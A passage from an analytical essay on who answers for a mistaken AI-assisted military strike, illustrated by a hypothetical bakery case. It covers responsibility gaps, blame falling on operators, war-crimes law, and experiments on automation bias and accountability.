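He then extends the argument to recommendations that do not look strange, where it is much weaker. Recognising a bakery does not require alien insight into strategy, and a photograph would be enough to identify one. Approving a system in general is also not the same as approving the particular image behind this nomination.

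Simpson's better example is about speed. In it, a ship's gun must hit 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds while an operator holds down a button. She is formally in control of every shot, but Simpson says that making her liable for mistakes would exploit her, since she has no time to make an informed decision. The analyst's eight seconds are not quite as bad, but a bakery doesn't require anyone to decide that fast.

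### Four different gaps

People on both sides of this argument often use "responsibility" to mean several things at once. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility, and the bakery strike could involve any of them.

A culpability gap exists when something wrong has happened and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. For example, an analyst did not know, a colonel relied on the analyst, and the engineers could not have foreseen the particular building involved.

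A gap in moral accountability exists when people cannot explain their reasons to one another. For example, a colonel might ask why a bakery was on the target list, and the analyst could tell her only that it scored 94 percent.

Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. It fails if a contractor keeps its ranking method secret, or if the government classifies a target folder and does nothing more.

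Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. People may fail to recognize this duty, or may be unable to fulfill it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of military personnel who know what the law requires but misuse a new system because they had too little training or their superiors pressured them.

These gaps can occur separately. A government might court-martial the analyst and publish nothing, or publish a full account that finds nobody to blame. Their remedies also differ. Software that explains its rankings would help the analyst answer the colonel, but would not make the government publish anything. Compensation would help the families without telling them who made the decision.

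Accountability comes with a person's role and does not depend on blame, so even a sound argument for a culpability gap would not show that nobody can answer for the bakery.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that culpability gaps are older than AI. Large bureaucracies have long produced what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that no one's share seems to deserve blame. The gap in active responsibility is the one an armed force can address before anyone dies. Someone assigned to check the system's records would see the eight-second approvals months before the strike.

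### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. She argues that the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the system held too much water, when water was actually draining through a stuck valve. No instrument showed the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human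 error.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning then stopped because the angle had become so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Before the crash, Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

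Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, but they don't certify how well the two work together. When the handover goes badly, the autopilot still counts as having worked, so the failure is attributed to the pilot. An analyst could be in the same position if software passes its accuracy tests but shows only a confidence score.

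Her third case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the woman, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove. The local police chief nonetheless suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company.

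Operators are not always blamed for an accident. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced them to the software after months of inquiry. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of blame right after a highly publicised accident, when they knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

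She chose her cases to illustrate a concept, so they do not show how often this happens. Some of the operators could also have acted differently. She accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover, and the Uber driver was looking down before the crash. An operator can deserve some blame and still get far too much of it. In the bakery case, the log records the analyst's eight seconds to the nearest tenth, but there may be no record of the decision to give him 400 nominations a shift beyond what someone remembers from a meeting.

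### The bakery strike in law

To convict an individual of a war crime, a prosecutor must generally prove a prohibited act, a guilty state of mind and a causal link to the harm. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) expects AI to complicate proof of all three. She reported that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system, so any account of who would be held responsible is partly a prediction.

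The act is the easiest of the three to prove when people approve each strike; here, the colonel signed the order. State of mind is much harder. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally, and an honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked that intent. The analyst thought the bakery was a relay centre, so however careless he was, he did not intentionally attack civilians.

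Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, might be enough in some courts. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read their statute more narrowly. Bo expects future cases to depend on knowledge and risk, and on omissions such as a failure to supervise. That would put the colonel at greater legal risk than the analyst. She could have known that her list of 40 buildings almost certainly contained an error, although she was probably right about any single building. It is unclear whether a court would treat knowing that the list contained an error as knowing that a particular building, such as a bakery, was listed wrongly.

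Causation depends on what the accused could foresee. Bo warns that an opaque model may make this impossible to test. The bakery case is fairly easy to investigate because investigators could recover the old image of the antenna, but they might never find out why a model gave that image a score of 94 percent.

Service members can also be tried for offences other than war crimes. Americans, for instance, can face a court martial for dereliction of duty through simple negligence. An analyst who ignored an instruction to open the latest photograph could be guilty of that without having committed a war crime.

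The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower than the view, often voiced by officers, that a commander is responsible for everything the unit does. It makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine therefore requires a crime by a subordinate. If the analyst made an honest mistake, he committed no crime for which the colonel could answer, and software does not count as a subordinate who can commit one. Bo notes that many people nevertheless see the commander as a complete solution to the accountability gap. The colonel can still be liable for her own part in ordering the strike, but then a court looks at what she herself knew and intended.

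State responsibility avoids most of these problems because a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces whether or not anyone can identify who made the decisive mistake. The conduct must still breach international law. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the ban on attacking civilians, though failing to take feasible precautions is a breach in its own right. A state that commits a breach owes full reparation, but this is hard to obtain. Foreign victims can seldom sue, and governments often pay condolence money without admitting fault.

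The result depends heavily on what the inquiry finds:

| What the inquiry finds | Analyst | Colonel | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had reason to doubt the nomination | No offence | No offence | Breach disputed |
| The analyst recognised the bakery and approved it anyway | Probably a war crime | Liable if she knew or should have known that analysts did this, and failed to act | Breach |
| The analyst skipped a photograph that he had orders to check | Possibly dereliction of duty | Depends on whether she tolerated the habit | Probably a breach of the duty of precaution |
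| The colonel knew that one nomination in ten was wrong and still demanded eight-second approvals | Probably no offence | Possibly a war crime, in a court that accepts recklessness | Probably a breach of the duty of precaution |

There is a real culpability gap in the first row, and it would also exist if the analyst had found the bakery in a paper file.

### Whether human soldiers answered for mistakes before

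The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes this last point about autonomous weapons. As Bo summarises his 2023 article, a soldier who attacks a vehicle he genuinely believes is an enemy tank commits no crime, even if it is full of civilians. The same is true of a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller concludes that machines create a special problem only if they widen the existing gap. He expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do, which would narrow the gap.

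Bo grants that the gap already exists but objects to the comparison. Nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors, so there is no baseline. Since people and software increasingly choose targets together, their errors are also hard to separate. Both objections are fair, but without a baseline it is also hard to claim that AI has widened the gap.

Heller is right that much of the supposed novelty disappears once we look at what happens to human soldiers. But he compares numbers of unpunished deaths, which covers only culpability. An armed force could halve its mistakes and still become worse at explaining the ones that remain. If the analyst had picked the bakery himself, he could at least have told the inquiry what he thought he saw.

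Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons may cause some deaths for which no one is to blame, on two conditions. The risk to non-combatants must be lower than it would be without the weapons, and as low as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this leaves engineers to decide how much safety is feasible, though the public should have a say. The conditions are also hard to meet, because an armed force would have to measure its errors both with and without the weapons.

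### Whether the gap is mostly unwillingness

Everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless, even without AI. Bo quotes a description by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan of how this happens. The targeteer thinks the commander forced an unrealistic casualty estimate. The commander thinks the decision was within the limits and rested on good information, and everybody blames the intelligence.

On this view, the gap is largely a choice. Bo attributes it partly to a lack of political will, a belief that some mistakes are inevitable, and laws that mainly punish intended harm. She suspects that officials use the word "mistake" to conceal recurring failures. In an essay for Just Security, Holland Michel adds that designers may be indemnified against liability and that the leaders who chose the system are unlikely to face a court martial. Governments granted those protections and could withdraw them.

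Unwillingness probably explains a good deal, but not everything, because the law on intent would protect an honest analyst even from a zealous prosecutor. Finding out how much it explains requires a proper investigation. On the first day everyone will say that nobody had reason to doubt the nomination, but that may look different once someone asks who knew that the antenna image was nine years old.

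The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Bo also quotes, says that the law of armed conflict "has a built-in accountability gap". She proposes making states pay for civilian harm in war whether or not they broke the law. The bakery's victims would get money without proving anyone's state of mind. They would still need an inquiry to learn what happened, and a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense.

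### Sharing responsibility

Another reply is that several people can answer for the same strike. The designer might answer for a screen that hid the date of the image, and the buyer for never testing the software on buildings in Country X. The colonel would answer for the pace, and the analyst for the photograph he did not open. Each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it, just as two people who plan a robbery together are both guilty of robbery.

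Holding each person responsible for their own part works well when each did something seriously wrong, but less well when a disaster grows out of many small faults, none of which would justify more than a reprimand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw a parallel with pollution, where it makes little sense to hold each individual liable for a tiny share. In such cases it is better to hold an institution responsible, such as the procurement office or the state.

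Simpson expects decision support to shift responsibility from commanders towards the institutions that authorise and regulate the software. That would be an improvement if those institutions answered for bad strikes. If commanders lose their responsibility and an approvals board never explains its decisions, the accountability gap widens.

### Whether treating the team as one unit helps

Sparrow's argument about machines also applies to teams, because a team cannot be imprisoned and has no feelings of its own, and disbanding it punishes only its human members, if anyone. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues that the capacity to decide and act is becoming distributed between people and machines and arises from their interaction. This describes well how the bakery got onto the list, but it would be a terrible answer to give the families,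 because nobody can put an interaction on trial.

Holland Michel (2024) argues in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* that responsibility for a joint decision may sometimes be harder to assign than responsibility for launching a fully autonomous weapon, where at least one person chose to launch it. With decision support, a faulty detection can lead a planner to overestimate a building's military value and someone else to send aircraft to it. If neither person could have detected the original error, it is hard to blame either of them.

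Explaining a failure by how the whole team worked doesn't require holding the whole team accountable for it. The interdependence table for the relay centre listed what the reviewer needed at each step, such as the date of an image. An armed force could add a column naming the person or office that must supply each item, so that there would be someone to ask when a dependency failed. In the bakery case, the software team would be responsible for displaying dates, the officer who schedules drone flights for supplying recent photographs, and the colonel for the time allowed for each approval.

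Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a similar test, called tracing. For each relevant action of the whole system, at least one person involved in designing or using it should understand what the system can and cannot do, and should know that others may rightly hold them to account. The test is sensible but incomplete, because a well-trained analyst who knows he will take the blame could pass it and still be a crumple zone. The owner of a dependency also needs the power to fix it, which may mean a budget, a say over the software or the right to slow things down.

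Studying the team can also protect the analyst. Even a careful reviewer cannot catch errors in a database that he shares with the software. To find out whether the analyst could have caught the error, investigators could show his screen to other analysts, with the same time limit and plenty of correct nominations mixed in. If half of them reject the bakery, the analyst should explain why he did not. If none of them do, the investigators should examine the choices of the people who set the database, the display and the pace. Accident investigators call this a substitution test. It is imperfect, because people who know they are being tested tend to be more alert than people near the end of a night shift.

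Holland Michel uses "accountability surface" for the degree to which an armed force as a whole can hold its people accountable for undue harm. He adapts the term from "attack surface", which computer security specialists use for the extent to which a system is open to hacking. Any new tool can be judged by whether it makes the accountability surface larger or smaller. This test has the advantage of covering a simple database as well as an autonomous weapon. It also covers poor accountability, such as punishing the wrong person or giving a soldier a stern talking-to for a decision that killed several civilians.

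The metaphor is a little confusing, since a large attack surface is bad and a large accountability surface is good. At one point Holland Michel describes the accountability surface as a measure of the gaps. He also gives no way to calculate it. One rough way would be to list the ways a strike could go wrong and count those that someone had the knowledge, power and duty to prevent. Adding people to the chain would not necessarily raise that count, and Holland Michel warns that more points of human involvement can make it harder to work out who is responsible.

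He advises armed forces to do this mapping before using a system, by asking who would ultimately be responsible for each way the software or its user might fail. He also rejects the present level of military accountability as a standard, because he considers it deeply imperfect. This is a reasonable answer to Heller, who shows that the old standard was low but gives no reason to keep it.

Treating the team as the unit therefore narrows the responsibility gap only if specific people or offices have been made responsible for each dependency in advance. Otherwise, a spokesman can say "the team failed" without naming anyone. Armed forces have a reason not to record these assignments, because the record would be evidence against senior officers and suppliers after a bad strike. Someone outside the chain of command would probably have to insist on it.

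## Laboratory experiments on following machine advice

The analyst in the bakery case had eight seconds and no recent photograph, but he might have approved the strike even with the photograph and ten minutes to look at it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied this behaviour by giving people a computer aid, deliberately making it err and counting how often they follow it. Their experiments provide measured catch rates to compare with the invented ones in the earlier arithmetic, though the participants were not making real strike decisions.

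### Early experiments on flying and missile control

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simple flight simulator with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them had the aid, which announced when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Of 100 such events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

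When the aid did not flag the six events, students who had it missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Psychologists call this an error of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. Students with the aid did this an average of 3.92 times out of six. Only one student never did it, and nearly a quarter did it every time.

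The aid still improved the students' overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89, but the aid alone would have scored 88. The students corrected 47 percent of its twelve errors, or between five and six, but got wrong about five of the events that it had handled correctly. They therefore added less than one point to the aid's own score.

The students guessed that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent for both its announcements and its instructions. They followed the aid even though they underrated it, so excessive trust does not explain their behavior well. This is a good reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

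In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that controllers could redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested a decision aid for these controllers on 64 students who had completed 90 minutes of training and passed a quiz. Each student twice chose a missile for a newly discovered target from a printed table, once with the computer's ranking of three candidates and once without. For half of the students the ranking was wrong because it did not account for a piece of intelligence the students had received.

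Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but it made no significant difference to their overall accuracy (p = 0.222). They did give more wrong answers when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). This evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests, because each student made only one decision with the aid, and those who saw a wrong ranking also had an extra fact to consider, which may have made their task harder. Cummings and Guerlain said that the result did not establish cause and effect, but they still dropped the ranking from their next prototype, which would only list the missiles that could reach the target.

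### A few seconds to decide

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the suggestion was right. Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with a suggestion. That average includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so they presumably changed their answer more often when the adviser disagreed.

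How much people knew about AI made some difference. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent for those with a modest background and 16 percent for those at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

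The curve, however, describes all switching, including switches to the right answer, which are not mistakes. In the practice rounds, with clear images and no time limit, participants got only 2.65 out of 5 right on average, barely better than chance. Someone that bad at recognising aircraft could reasonably take almost any advice. The top of the curve also depends on few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. A more useful result is that, among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew a lot about AI were right nearly 70 percent of the time when they changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, compared with about half the time for those who knew little.

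In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the stakes more vivid by reminding participants that a mistake could kill children. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

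In the laboratory version, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72 percent before the advice to 54 percent after a disagreement. In an online version with 423 people, participants reversed 67 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their mind, and people became more confident even though the agreement gave them no information.

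These numbers are alarming, but the participants had some reason to defer. The robot had told them it was fallible, but they never learned whether it had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. They were also unsure of their own answers, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100, and an unsure person who thinks a partner is better at the task should often defer. Holbrook and colleagues did not test a human adviser, so some of what they call overtrust in AI may be a general tendency to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn compared human and AI advisers and found that, when they described the adviser as thoroughly tested, people switched their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI.

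*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), which was partly about reading brain signals, had the shortest deadline of these experiments. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets searched a dim landscape from a drone's viewpoint and had 2.5 seconds to classify each object, while a coloured marker showed the AI's answer. In some blocks the colour appeared instantly and was right 78 percent of the time. In others it took roughly another second or more and was right 90 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 50 percent of the time with the instant advice and 61 percent with the delayed advice. When the AI was right, they were right 87 percent of the time with the instant advice and 90 percent with the delayed advice.

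Baker and colleagues' conclusion that instant advice produces "blind compliance" is too strong. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who blindly copied a wrong AI would have scored zero, but these participants scored 50 percent. The two versions differed in reliability as well as speed, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of timing. Part of the gap may also exist because anyone who pressed the button early in the delayed condition answered before seeing the advice.

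Baker and colleagues also simulated groups by combining the answers of every possible set of eight participants, giving more weight to quicker responses. These groups were right every time when the delayed AI was wrong, but only 74 percent of the time when the instant AI was wrong. Adding people helps less when the same wrong marker has misled many of them. Because the groups were simulated, participants could not discuss what they saw with one another.

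### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

A person who follows some bad advice may still do better with the machine than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

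Human-AI pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. This fits the earlier formula, which requires a more discerning reviewer when the machine is more accurate.

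They illustrate the pattern with one study that used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. The table lists those two tasks alongside the experiments described above. The pair figures for the strike decisions and the drone search are calculated from the rates the experimenters reported.

| Task | Machine alone (% right) | Person alone (% right) | Pair (% right) |
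|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight, 1999 | 88 | 84 | 89 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 73 | 55 | 69 |
| Bird images | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Simulated strike decisions, laboratory version | 50 | 72 | about 63 |
| Drone search, instant AI | 78 | not measured | about 79 |
| Drone search, delayed AI | 90 | not measured | about 87 |

The strike decisions do not fit this pattern. People made much better decisions than the robot, yet its advice made their decisions worse. They had no information about when it was likely to be right, and it was in fact equally likely to be right in every case. In the drone search, participants caught more of the delayed AI's errors than of the instant AI's, but the delayed AI made so few errors that overruling it did more harm than good.

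Removing the reviewer because of these averages would be rash. The experiments varied enormously, so the average is a poor predictor of how any one system will perform. Vaccaro and colleagues used measures such as accuracy and quality, which do not count a wrong strike as worse than a missed target. They also had to exclude tasks that a person or a machine cannot do alone. An analyst could not search all the data behind Maven unaided, for example, so comparing aided and unaided performance on that task makes little sense.

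The type of task mattered too. Pairing people with machines led to an average loss in performance when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as an analyst does when approving or rejecting a target. There was an average gain on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Drafting a course of action with a language model is closer to these creative tasks. But only about a tenth of the results came from them, and the pooled experiments end in mid-2023, before today's models.

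### Why people go along with a wrong answer

One possible reason is that checking takes effort. Skitka tested this by removing the effort. She asked 70 students to imagine that they were piloting an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They mostly followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had not looked at the gauges, rather than having weighed and dismissed them.

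That is a sensible reading, but she did not record where participants looked, and asking the question on paper also removes the joystick and the time pressure. In two further scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, students tended to side with whichever source called for action, whether the computer or the gauges. Some apparent obedience to machines may therefore be a preference for action. A target nomination also calls for action, but unlike shutting down a reactor, launching a missile is not the cautious choice. Participants in Holbrook's experiments were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

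People may also defer to a machine because it seems to be an expert. Participants who rated Holbrook's robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often. Online participants rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and people who have just taken a robot's advice have a motive to think well of it. Horowitz and Kahn avoided this problem by assigning the adviser's credentials at random. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. The effect was larger among people who already trusted AI.

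Oktenli argues in *Military AI* that operators defer to AI confidence scores without being able to interpret them. A score of 87 percent is informative under the conditions in which engineers tested the system but means very little elsewhere, and it looks the same on the screen in both cases. This is a good argument about what the scores mean, but Oktenli names no studies showing how people respond to them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference, on average, to how well human-AI pairs performed. Scores may still have helped in some experiments and misled people in others.

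None of the military experiments here used a language model. Holbrook's experiment came closest, comparing talking robots with a silent one that only displayed its verdict in a text box. Online participants reversed their identifications in 68 to 69 percent of disagreements with the talking robots and 65 percent with the silent one. The effect was large even without conversation, which added only a little to it. However, the talking robots followed a script and could not argue their case as a chatbot can.

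There is surprisingly little direct experimental evidence that time pressure makes people follow machine advice, though officers would probably give that explanation first. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had 16 people, mostly students, match missiles to missions in five minutes. In one of the two sessions, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. The odds of a participant using the automated planner were twice as high in that session, and scores did not change significantly. But using the planner more was not a mistake, because its solutions always met the essential requirements. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used it but had been too rushed to think of it.

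Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, but those rounds changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible. None of these experiments varied the time limit alone while giving people wrong advice. It seems very likely that people handle wrong advice worse in eight seconds than in two minutes, but how much worse is a guess.

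An independent source should also help, but people may not use it even when it is available. The students in the flight simulator had perfectly reliable gauges on the same screen and still followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. Holbrook's participants could check only against memory and reversed their choices in 58 to 67 percent of disagreements. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and none of these studies ran the same task with and without a second source. Still, a recent photograph of the bakery would do little good if the analyst never looked at it.

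Finally, people may fear being blamed if they override the machine wrongly. Mosier, Skitka and Heers came closest to testing this, with pilots in airline-style computerised cockpits. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Students in the flight simulator who felt that the aid had taken responsibility off their hands made more errors. Both findings are correlations, and may arise because careful people feel more responsible.

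Neither study tested whether people follow machine advice because they fear overriding it, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Testing it would require an experiment that penalised mistaken overrides more harshly than mistaken approvals, as an armed force might if an analyst rejected a launcher as a target and it went on to kill friendly troops. The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there. This matters to investigators because an analyst who says after a strike that the screen showed a relay centre may honestly believe it, even if it did not.

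### When people reject good advice

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which Horowitz and Kahn define as discarding an algorithm in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence for relying on it. They cite a 2015 paper in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* which reported that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Rejecting advice can be as dangerous as accepting it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers because the computer sets the angle of climb and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

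Much of the difference between the two findings is probably due to whether people can see the machine's mistakes. Holbrook's participants never found out that the robot was wrong, so they never had the experience of seeing it fail, which is what puts people off algorithms. Targeting analysts could be in much the same position, since they may never learn of an error either. If they do see one conspicuous failure, they may distrust the system even on tasks it does well.

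Confidence in one's own ability also affects whether people follow advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong. In Holbrook's laboratory, participants who kept their answer had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. This pattern is reassuring only if confident people are also skilled, because an officer who is confident but wrong may reject advice that would have helped.

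What people hear about a machine beforehand can also discourage them from using it. Boussemart and colleagues told their participants that the automated planner would give a correct but probably imperfect plan. Some refused to use it, usually because they thought they could do better by hand. The participant with the best score under time pressure accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then improved how it handled one pair of missiles. This is roughly how designers hope people will use these systems, though it was only one person.

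People seem especially wary of a machine's moral judgement. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none described following its advice blindly. People's written reasons are weaker evidence than their behaviour, but these suggest that an officer might refuse to let software decide whether a strike is justified and still accept its identification of the building as a relay centre. Whether the strike is justified depends almost entirely on that identification.

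### How far a laboratory resembles a targeting cell

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn defend their choice of civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no obvious reason to expect them to differ from civilians. But junior personnel would surely have enough training to identify aircraft better than chance. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right about why some pairs succeed, that skill would help them recognize which outputs to reject. Training doesn't guarantee good judgment, however, since the professional pilots whom Mosier and colleagues studied also made both kinds of error.

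Participants in these studies knew that their decisions would not kill anyone. Holbrook's participants reported taking the task seriously, and their reluctance to reclassify civilians as enemies supports this. But people in a laboratory have their own reasons to comply. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* mentions participants who followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about being in an experiment. A sergeant on a night shift is unlikely to comply for that reason, but may do so because a superior officer is waiting for the list.

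The tasks were also short. The flight simulator sessions involved just over an hour of flying, Holbrook's participants made twelve decisions, and the missile controllers made two. None of this resembles the bakery analyst's 400 nominations a shift, let alone months of such shifts. Experimenters also need many errors to count, so they make their machines wrong in a tenth to a half of cases. Users of a system that fails once in 500 times would have far fewer reminders that checking is worthwhile, and might catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

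Other differences favour the real analyst, who may be able to consult colleagues and a legal adviser and, for a planned target, may have weeks in which someone can request vetting. Participants in the experiments worked alone with one machine for a few seconds or minutes. The results are therefore a better guide to an attack on a missile launcher that has just left its shelter than to an attack on the relay centre.

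## Experiments on getting people to question machine advice

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used the flight simulator again to test whether people check a machine more carefully when they are accountable for their work. They held different groups of students accountable for overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, the speed of their responses, or how well they tracked a moving target with the joystick. One group was accountable for nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy noticed more of the events that the aid missed and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this benefit.

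People prepare for the questions they expect. A colonel who asks her analysts every evening how many nominations they cleared is holding them accountable for speed.

Ordering people to check a machine's advice differs from holding them accountable for being right. Skitka's report to NASA describes another experiment on the simulator, with 144 students flying alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another group that they must. Students who had to check followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the others, which was not a significant difference. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect either. People can obey a rule about checking by glancing at a gauge without taking in what it shows. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because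 nobody was going to question these students about whether they had checked.

Holding people accountable for outcomes has its own problems outside the laboratory. The simulator's gauges were always right, so students could be accurate if they checked them. The analyst in the bakery case had no recent photograph, and the threat of an inquiry would not have changed that. Outcomes also depend on luck, and an analyst who carelessly approves 400 nominations may never learn about the bad ones.

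A third option is to ask people to justify how they used the machine. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, found that students who felt accountable for how they used it made fewer errors, like the pilots described earlier. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on pilots, perhaps because professionals already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little.

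In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published experiments on accountability in people working with automation. One was the simulator study from 2000. The other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, appears to be the closest to a military test, although its 52 participants were undergraduates. They performed a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students who had to account for their performance.

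Wilkins points out that the experimenter in earlier studies was present as an authority figure, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. He also cites a review that found accountability works best when people learn about it before they decide and do not know their audience. An analyst usually knows his audience very well, so he can prepare the justification his superior would like to hear.

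Accountability slows decisions. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy took longer to decide. Higher stakes may also help people question machine advice. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) reports that people discounted wrong advice more often when more depended on the result, whether or not they saw an explanation. An officer choosing targets presumably already feels that the stakes are high, so there is less room for improvement.

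Some kinds of scrutiny merely make people accept less advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on an AI's recommendations when a human resources evaluator could see how often they followed them. To reproduce this drop in the comparison group, the experimenter had to randomly overrule 14 percent of the recommendations its members had accepted. An armed force that ranked analysts by how often they overrode the software could expect many mistaken overrides.

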